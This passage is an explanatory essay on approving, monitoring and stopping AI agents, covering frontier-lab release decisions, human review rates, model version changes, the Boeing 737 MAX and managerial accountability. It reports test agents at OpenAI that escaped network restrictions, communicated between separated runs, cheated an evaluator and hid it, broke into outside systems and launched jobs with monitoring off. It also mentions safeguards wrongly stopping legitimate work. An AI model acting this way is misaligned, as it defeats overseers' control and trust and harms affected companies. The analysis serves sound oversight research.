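By the bank regulators' standard of effective challenge, both arrangements provide expertise but little independence. The advisers work for the company, and the people who decide are also responsible for its commercial success. Anthropic partly makes up for this by sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

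Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report omits something important. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing these reviews before the board sees the report.

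A new model does not automatically get a new risk report. When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, for example, its policy required an additional analysis only if the company judged the model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it had already analysed in public. The policy sets no measure of "significantly", so several modest improvements could add up to a large one without any single release clearly requiring a new analysis, although the regular risk reports should eventually cover the combined change.

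### Internal use comes first

Employees usually get a model before customers do and often give it more access. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August. Such agents might be able to influence how the company trains or tests its next model. Using a model internally is therefore a separate decision from releasing it, with different risks.

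The public may learn about that decision late. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next risk report must also cover how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still seems reasonable. This review can improve later decisions, but the model may already have been writing the company's code for months.

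Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must protect against misbehaviour by a model rated High in cybersecurity before using it internally on a large scale. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company had strong reason to separate them because its most serious known incident began during testing.

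### What OpenAI had approved before the Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI ran training and cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to keep its agents away from outside systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established, report that the agents acted without a person directing the individual steps. The agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

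OpenAI had set agents to practise attacks inside a closed environment, not to attack another company. The case for allowing the tests therefore depended on the environment being closed, and the unauthorised traffic that engineers noticed in May was evidence that it was not. The engineers did not understand the traffic until July, but they did not need a full explanation to justify a pause. Large networks produce many harmless oddities, and a company that stopped work for each one would get little done, but an unexplained connection out of a closed hacking test is a much better reason to stop than most.

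OpenAI missed another chance when it rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up. The agents built a new board soon after the evaluations restarted. Whoever restarted the evaluations in effect approved them again while the cause of the problem remained.

It is unclear who at OpenAI could have stopped the runs in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that every developer should name someone with the authority to stop a system, not just recommend stopping it. They take the rocket launch as their example, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown without anyone having to be persuaded first. An engineer who sees strange traffic needs that authority, because the agents may have moved on by the time she persuades her manager and her manager persuades the research team.

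After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, the agents under test had weaker safeguards than a customer's agents would have had. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, since they want to measure what a model can do without them. But removing them makes a test riskier than ordinary use, so the test needs its own approval.

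An incident soon tested the new controls. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's configuration, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Pistillo and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own report, write that a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

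OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem, but it was still slow to stop one. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident that staff should dismiss an alert or pause the agents within 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without each project needing its own off switch. Control Room will save very little time if staff spent the two and a half hours working out what they were seeing, or looking for someone with the authority to decide, rather than shutting the run down.

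### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to decide how dangerous Astra was while dealing with the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first conclusion about Astra's danger the morning after the company reached it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
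| 18 August | It would tighten safeguards at every stage of training |
| 28 August | It could restart a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra went on the market, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI evaluated Astra with automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known security flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, it found more unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

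The framework's definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The evidence OpenAI described falls somewhat short of that, so experts had to judge how far a few impressive successes would extend to other systems. They chose the more cautious answer, which required the company to spend more time and money. Outsiders have little reason to object to judgement that favours caution in this way.

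OpenAI's other judgement, that its safeguards were good enough, deserves more scrutiny because it allowed the company to start selling the model. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not specify those safeguards, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out soon after publication. OpenAI therefore had to work out the standard while preparing the first model that had to meet it.

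The start of the duty to halt is also debatable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence on Astra as preliminary in mid-August. The company paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it acted before its framework required it to. A critic can reply that a company that decides when it has crossed a threshold also controls when its obligations begin.

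The evidence for Astra's safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, leaving other layers of protection to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also used some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its job. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI knew that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but released it because it judged that Astra made up for this by breaking restrictions less often overall.

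The restrictions are a sensible way to act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with more defenders to follow. Ordinary customers got a version with tighter limits. OpenAI could learn from a few closely watched users before extending access, much as the insurer might start its agent on claims of up to $500.

The restrictions can also affect customers outside cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company connects its own software to the model, the task stops. If that happened to 1% of the insurer's claims, handlers would have to complete 20 half-finished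 claims a day.

OpenAI's approval process can end in a decision not to release a model. The company released Astra, but in September it shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

### How little of the agents' work people review

In their November report, Pistillo and colleagues examine how much of their development work AI developers have already delegated to agents. They divide this delegation into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it.

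Agents already do most of the work by some measures. As of November, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure how much agents do, but not how much they contribute to progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI monitors to look for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, and people examine only some of the cases the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's account of its monitoring in March that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records from its internal coding agents went to people for review. Anthropic does not publish its total number of records, so they worked out that total from other figures.

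| Step | Anthropic's most-used internal platform |
|---|---|
| Share of transcripts that the monitors flag | 1 to 2 in every 1,000 |
| Flagged transcripts a week | About 100,000 |
| Implied total a week | 50 million to 100 million |
| Transcripts that people review a week | About 50 |
| Implied share that people review | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The arithmetic is right, and it means people review at most about one transcript in a million. But the inputs are rounded and come from separate Anthropic documents. Pistillo and colleagues use the more cautious figure of less than 0.01% as their headline for both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's figure predates the Hugging Face incident, after which the company expanded its monitoring.

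The figures behind the headline count only dedicated safety reviews, a qualification that the report's summary leaves out. They exclude, for example, an engineer's review of her agent's code before she uses it. People may therefore see much more than 0.01% of what agents do, although they may be checking whether the code works rather than whether the agent misbehaved.

Review can be good even if people read only a small share of the transcripts. If the monitors reliably picked out the 50 worst transcripts each week, reading the other millions would be a waste of time. The quality of review depends on how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the people, and nobody outside the companies knows that number. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that feed into it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for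 human reviewers as future work. The monitors also have gaps, and OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring switched off.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that the companies plant known flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many go unnoticed, as the insurer could with planted errors. US airport security already does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. They would also measure how long people take to review and fix a problem, and they worry that an incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take about two years. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, but software filters out nearly all of them, so a backlog like this would form only if there were a surge of cases that needed human review.

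### People still decide, but from what agents give them

Developers have delegated decision-making the least. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to release a model. These people include chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees.

The summary of their report suggests instead that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. In support, it cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. The figure therefore shows that agents have taken over a good deal of the work, but not that they have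 begun to approve models.

The more immediate concern is that agents shape what the human approvers see. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents generate data for tests of new models and summarise, filter and analyse the results. A chief executive who reads a ten-page summary of a million test results depends on whatever selected its contents. In one trial they cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option picked that option 86% of the time. One cannot tell how much the agents influenced them without knowing how often they would have picked it anyway, but the result is a good reason to let approvers see some of the raw evidence.

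Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions but has not specified which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to develop common disclosure rules. Developers would list the decisions they reserve for people, report any that an agent made anyway, and test approvers by giving them deliberately flawed proposals. These proposals are useful even if full automation is not near, because a company can start to rely on an agent's recommendations long before it gives the agent formal authority over decisions.

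### Whether developers should decide for themselves

Developers have a reasonable case for making release decisions themselves. They know their models better than anyone else does, and they can act within hours when a problem appears. They have also shown that they will sometimes accept losses. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

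Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Since rewriting the policy in February, the company has promised to delay mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, or as long as it believes that lead is significant.

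Critics reply that this reasoning can excuse almost any release, because a competitor is nearly always close behind. Developers also face enormous financial pressure to release their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. A company that delays a release has to keep paying for such agreements. Companies can also weaken their own policies, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, though it did so openly and gave its reasons.

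The developers' argument from expertise supports letting them assess their own models, but it does not show that they alone should decide whether to approve them. Their argument from competition supports common rules, which both companies accept to some extent. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies governing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to apply its safety recommendations, and OpenAI calls for shared standards in its November essay. There is still disagreement over how much power outsiders should have before such rules exist.

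In September, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who would have permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details were still open. Embedded evaluators could see far more than outsiders who review a finished report. They might read test results before executives do, talk to the engineers, and notice when a worrying result is left out of the summary.

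Rosenbacke and colleagues object that, with most developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They would eventually give a supervisor the power to stop a system, first by contract and later by law. For now they ask only that developers publish who can say no, how long they have had that power, how often anyone has used it, and whether anyone has tested that a stop works. Developers could answer those questions without revealing how their models work.

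Access can also be narrower than it sounds. Pistillo and colleagues report that the published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far, carried out by the evaluation organisation METR at Anthropic, left out most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was also dropped. A pledge of employee-level access is more useful if it specifies what evaluators may publish and who may narrow the scope of their work.

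Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's own engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May. An evaluator would have helped only if she had time to investigate and someone at OpenAI was required to keep the runs stopped until she had an answer.

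## When the system changes after approval

Developers revise their models after release and eventually retire them. The insurer's sign-off covers one version of the claims agent, with particular instructions, doing a particular kind of work. If any of these changes, the insurer may be running a system that nobody approved, even though the sign-off document hasn't changed.

### What can change

| What changes | Example at the insurer | Who controls it | Where it would show |
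|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A newer version replaces the one in the trial | The developer, or the vendor that built the agent | The version name in the agent's records |
| The instructions | A manager adds a line about water damage | The insurer or the vendor | A log of edits, if anyone keeps one |
| Tools and data | The customer database starts to include new policy wording | The insurer and its suppliers | Records of software and data updates |
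| The work | A hailstorm doubles the number of roof claims | Nobody | Claims statistics |
| The people | The analyst who knew the agent's weak spots leaves | The insurer | Staff records, though nobody may make the connection |

The insurer can see most of these changes if it looks, but only the developer can see some changes to the model. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers more readable and kept the name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026). A developer can also change the filters around a model or its hidden instructions, and the customer may notice only that the answers are different.

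In the OpenAI forum thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a user called ShaggyBeats complained that a ChatGPT menu setting had begun to run GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5. A reply confirmed the switch. ShaggyBeats had seen no warning but admitted that OpenAI's emails go into a promotions folder. An insurer could also miss a notice if the developer sent it to an employee who had left.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

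In aviation, a change of this kind contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed and only when it received signals of both a steep angle to the airflow and unusual g-forces. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing's first safety assessment covered that version.

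In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could now set MCAS off. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser, and two activations without a correction could move it almost as far as it would go. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

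The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilots and engineers who flew the aircraft knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not updated the technical description it gave the FAA for its safety review.

The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing, whose employees did certification work on the agency's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a panel of US and foreign authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's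 proposals properly, and that Boeing staff doing this certification work faced "undue pressures". Reuters quotes the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

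MCAS was ordinary software, and engineers could have traced what one bad sensor would do, so opacity does not explain the failure. Different people each knew part of the new design, but nobody was required to put the parts together and reassess it. The insurer could make the same mistake if it tested its agent on claims of up to $500 and later raised the limit to $2,000. If the head of claims told the vendor and the IT team but not the validator, the sign-off would still be based on tests of claims up to $500.

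### Fixing the version

The simplest way to prevent unapproved changes to a model is to keep using the same version. A company that connects its software to a model through an application programming interface (API) can often specify a dated version. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, lists gpt-5-2025-08-07. An agent set to use a dated version should keep getting the same model until OpenAI shuts it down, although the model's developer may still change the filters around it.

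A fixed version also keeps its faults, so an insurer that stayed with Sol would miss Astra's better resistance to instructions hidden in letters. The developer decides when to withdraw the version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main API models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it may withdraw a model sooner for safety or legal reasons. An insurer that ran a model with published weights on its own computers could keep it indefinitely, but would have to find and fix problems itself.

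Customers who use a model through ChatGPT get much less time. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, on 14 October. The Russian report *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026) covered the announcement on 17 September, about four weeks before the removal. The change applied to business plans too, and OpenAI told customers to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that named the model. API customers could keep using it, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains. In January, OpenAI (2026) had given ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement.

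### When validation takes eight weeks

Suppose the insurer needs eight weeks to validate a model, including the trial and an independent review. Whether that is too slow depends on what the insurer is trying to keep up with.

| Period | Length | Compared with an eight-week validation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a leading model stayed in first place | About 7 weeks | Ends a week before validation does |
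| Notice before GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT | About 4 weeks | 4 weeks too short |
| GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT, from release to removal | 25 weeks | Leaves 17 weeks of use |
| Minimum notice for a main API model | About 26 weeks | Leaves 18 weeks to spare |
| August 2025 version of GPT-5 in the API, from release to planned shutdown | 70 weeks | Leaves 62 weeks of use |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index. It counted 17 models that held first place between February 2024 and June 2026. Any increase in score counts as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some leads would last longer under a stricter test. But new models arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*.

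An insurer can ignore most new model releases and plan around the date its current model will be retired, because a model settles claims just as well after a better one comes out. If the insurer insisted on using the leading model, another would usually overtake it before validation ended. Restarting validation each time might mean never approving anything.

If its agent had been built on ChatGPT, the insurer would have had to spend four weeks in October either running an unapproved model or settling claims without the agent, even if it had begun validating a replacement on the day of the announcement. Six months' notice is enough for three validations in a row, so the insurer could reject two replacements and still approve a third in time. An eight-week validation is therefore manageable for an API customer, provided that someone reads the notice and starts promptly.

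### Repeating the same tests

When the insurer has to change models, it can run the old and new versions on the same set of claims. Comparing only the total number of errors would hide changes in which claims go wrong. Suppose each version gets 30 of 3,000 claims wrong, but only 10 of those claims are the same. The new version has then fixed 20 errors and introduced 20 others. At that rate, it would get about 290 claims a month wrong that the old version would have paid correctly, and handlers who had learned the old version's weak spots would be checking the wrong claims.

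The claims on which the versions differ also show whether one is better overall. Let b be the number that only the new version gets wrong and c the number that only the old version gets wrong. The error rate has changed by

(b − c)/n

where n is the number of claims in the test. If b is 25 and c is 10, the rate has risen by 0.5 percentage points. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time, so the insurer should suspect that the new version is worse.

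A standard test set becomes less useful as it ages, because it lacks new kinds of claim and because staff who keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes may improve its score without improving its work. The insurer should add recent claims regularly, withhold some from the people who write the instructions, and keep its own copy of all test material. OpenAI planned to close its Evals platform, where customers could build and run such tests, on 30 November 2026, with about six months' notice. An insurer that stored its tests only there could have lost them while preparing to change models.

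### Changes that cancel the sign-off

Rerunning the tests after a change helps only if someone knows that the change requires it. The approver can list in the sign-off which changes need new approval, so that nobody has to argue about it when a change is made.

| Change | What the sign-off could require |
|---|---|
| A lower spending limit or fewer kinds of claim | Apply it at once and inform the approver |
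| New wording in the instructions | Repeat the standard tests; the validator approves the change or sends it to the approver |
| A new model or tool | Full validation and a new sign-off |
| A higher spending limit, or power to refuse claims | A new sign-off, based on tests of the added decisions |
| A kind of claim that was rare or absent in the trial | Send those claims to handlers until the insurer has tested them |
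| The agent's owner leaves | A named successor takes over within a month, or the agent's authority ends |

Small changes are the hardest to handle. If ten edits to the instructions each raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, every edit might look harmless, but together they would cause 440 more wrong payments a month. The validator should therefore compare each new version with the one the approver signed off, not with last month's. If the list is so strict that staff need new approval for every corrected typo, they may stop reporting their edits.

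### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes before they make them. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For instance, the maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another type of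 scanner and to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one.

Through 2025, only a small minority of newly authorised AI devices had such a plan. This may be partly because manufacturers have to know their future changes in some detail when they apply, and many do not.

The insurer could use the same method for changes it controls. Its approver might agree in advance that the agent can start settling garden fence claims once it has handled 1,000 old ones with no more than five errors. The method suits a switch to a new general-purpose model less well, because the insurer cannot describe beforehand how the new model will differ from the old one. The approver can still decide in advance which tests a replacement must pass, but someone should look at the results before the switch, since a new model may fail in ways the old tests were not designed to catch.

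### Stopping the agent

Some changes will get past all of these controls, and the insurer will notice them only when the agent starts making mistakes. The insurer then has to stop the agent quickly. Any claims handler should be able to pause it without asking permission, because a mistaken pause of an hour delays only about 250 claims. Only the approver should be able to allow a restart, after someone has found the cause or restricted the agent enough to make the cause harmless. The pause must also cover any helper agents and scheduled tasks, which may have their own credentials and could keep running after the main agent stops.

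When the agent stops, some claims will be partly processed. Claims it has not opened can go straight to handlers. If it has assessed a claim but not paid it, a handler should redo the assessment, since the fault that stopped the agent may have affected it. A payment already with the bank may be impossible to recall, and a handler who cannot see it might pay the claimant twice. The payments system should therefore hold any second payment on a claim until a person confirms it.

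The insurer also needs people who can take over when the agent is stopped. If a handler needs 15 minutes to settle a claim, 2,000 claims a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people. If the insurer has kept 25, they can settle 800 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 1,200 a day. After two working weeks, 12,000 claimants are waiting. Once the agent resumes handling new claims, the 25 people need another three weeks to clear the backlog. An insurer that cannot afford more handlers could arrange temporary help from another firm, or keep its old rule-based software ready for the simplest claims.

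The remaining handlers may also have lost some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, the insurer has good reason to let handlers settle some ordinary claims every week, even when the agent could do it more cheaply.

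The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight could stop MCAS by using switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. According to the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, the crew did this but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Besides a way to stop MCAS, the crew needed a way to move the stabiliser themselves at the speed they were flying.

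An insurer can test its fallback by rehearsing a stop on an ordinary working day. It should measure how long after the order the last payment goes out, how many claims are left half finished, and how many the handlers can settle by evening. With 25 handlers, a full day's rehearsal would leave about 1,200 claims waiting, which they could clear in a day and a half once the agent was back. Because the delay would hurt claimants, the insurer might begin with an hour and build up to a full day. Even in an hour, it could discover that the only person able to disable the agent's account is on holiday, or that the handlers lost access to the payments screen months ago because they had stopped using it.

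## Who answers when an approved system does harm

Stopping a faulty agent does not repay the people it has already underpaid. Suppose the claims agent cut 10% from every claim by people who write poor English, and nobody noticed for three months. These people make about 2,200 claims a month. If the correct payment averaged $600, the average underpayment was $60 per claim, and the insurer kept $396,000 that it owed.

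The insurer owes that money under its policies, whether a person or an agent worked out the amounts, and claimants do not have to show how the model works. But few people will sue over $60, and most will not know they are owed anything, so someone at the insurer or a regulator has to find the pattern. People will then ask who is to blame, and may start with whoever was closest to the payments.

### The handler who approved the payments

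If a claims handler approved each payment, the records contain her name, and she may be blamed when the system does harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

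A fatal crash in Arizona partly fits this description. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber did too little to check whether its safety drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who police said was streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have braked, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had chosen the software and how closely to supervise its drivers.

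The claims handler, who had 14 seconds for each claim, may have had much less control than Vasquez. The lawyer Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that someone must have the power to suspend the system and must accept responsibility when it fails.

The usual reply to Elish is that naming a person as responsible still changes behaviour. A manager who might have to pay a fine herself has a reason to ask for the test results before she signs. Mills suggests that personal accountability could discourage firms racing to adopt AI from treating regulators' penalties as another cost. This argument is persuasive for people who can refuse a system, delay it or pay for more tests. It does not apply to the handler, because fear of blame gives her no more time to read. An approver can be in the same position if the insurer gives her the title but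 no budget for a trial and no power to postpone the launch.

### What the UK expects of senior managers

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to put responsibility on people who have power. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Each firm makes named managers responsible for parts of its business, records each manager's role in a Statement of Responsibilities, and asks the regulator to approve the managers. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against her personally, but it has to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

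The regime has no separate post for AI, and David Geale of the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it does not need one, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, while the chief risk officer is normally responsible for risk controls. But the firm doubts that a manager in charge of insurance claims could escape responsibility by pointing to either of them. All three could therefore be held responsible for the claims agent, so the insurer should record which of them made each decision.

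Regulators have already applied the test of reasonable steps to a manager who relied on someone else's system. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform. Technical failures began immediately and affected a large share of its 5.2 million customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, later fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had told the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence from the supplier. The PRA also found that he had not made sure TSB kept reassessing the supplier's capacity, and had not thought hard enough about whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

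Abarca failed because he did not ask for more evidence when he could have, not because he could not explain how the software worked. The same standard would work for a manager responsible for an opaque model. She cannot explain why the agent chose a particular amount, but she can find out how many claims the insurer tested, whether anyone compared groups of claimants, what the agent may do without permission, and who can stop it. The model's opacity does not excuse her if she never asked. Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" may be unrealistic, but a manager can ask for a trial on the insurer's own claims without the vendor's cooperation.

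The FCA's position is similar. According to Mondaq, its October guidance requires senior managers to understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area, but not to be experts in the technical detail. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The complaint would be fair if the FCA expected managers to explain every output, but a manager who cannot get enough evidence to judge a risk can still refuse the system or give it fewer powers.

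It is less clear how much understanding is enough. In January the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA's October publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That reminder leaves open what would count as a defence.

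The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a hard example. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, although advisers have warned her that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody can prevent. Her company adds imperfect safeguards. The tool cuts the average time for a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that this is arguable.

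For the claims agent, 5% would be 2,200 people a month. The manager's defence is much stronger on the day she approves the tool than three months later. She may reasonably accept a risk that nobody can measure in advance, but once complaints reveal the failures, letting the tool run with the same powers is a new decision, made with better evidence.

The regime may soon loosen. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a Bill that would repeal detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities and let firms notify the FCA of some appointments instead of seeking approval first. Much depends on the rules regulators write afterwards. Reducing paperwork need not reduce accountability, but regulators should keep some version of the statement, because without one, managers can dispute who was responsible when something fails.

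### The firm that uses the system

A customer cannot sue an AI system because it is not a legal person, as the Law Commission has confirmed for English law. Air Canada nevertheless tried to distance itself from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could book at the full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

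In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

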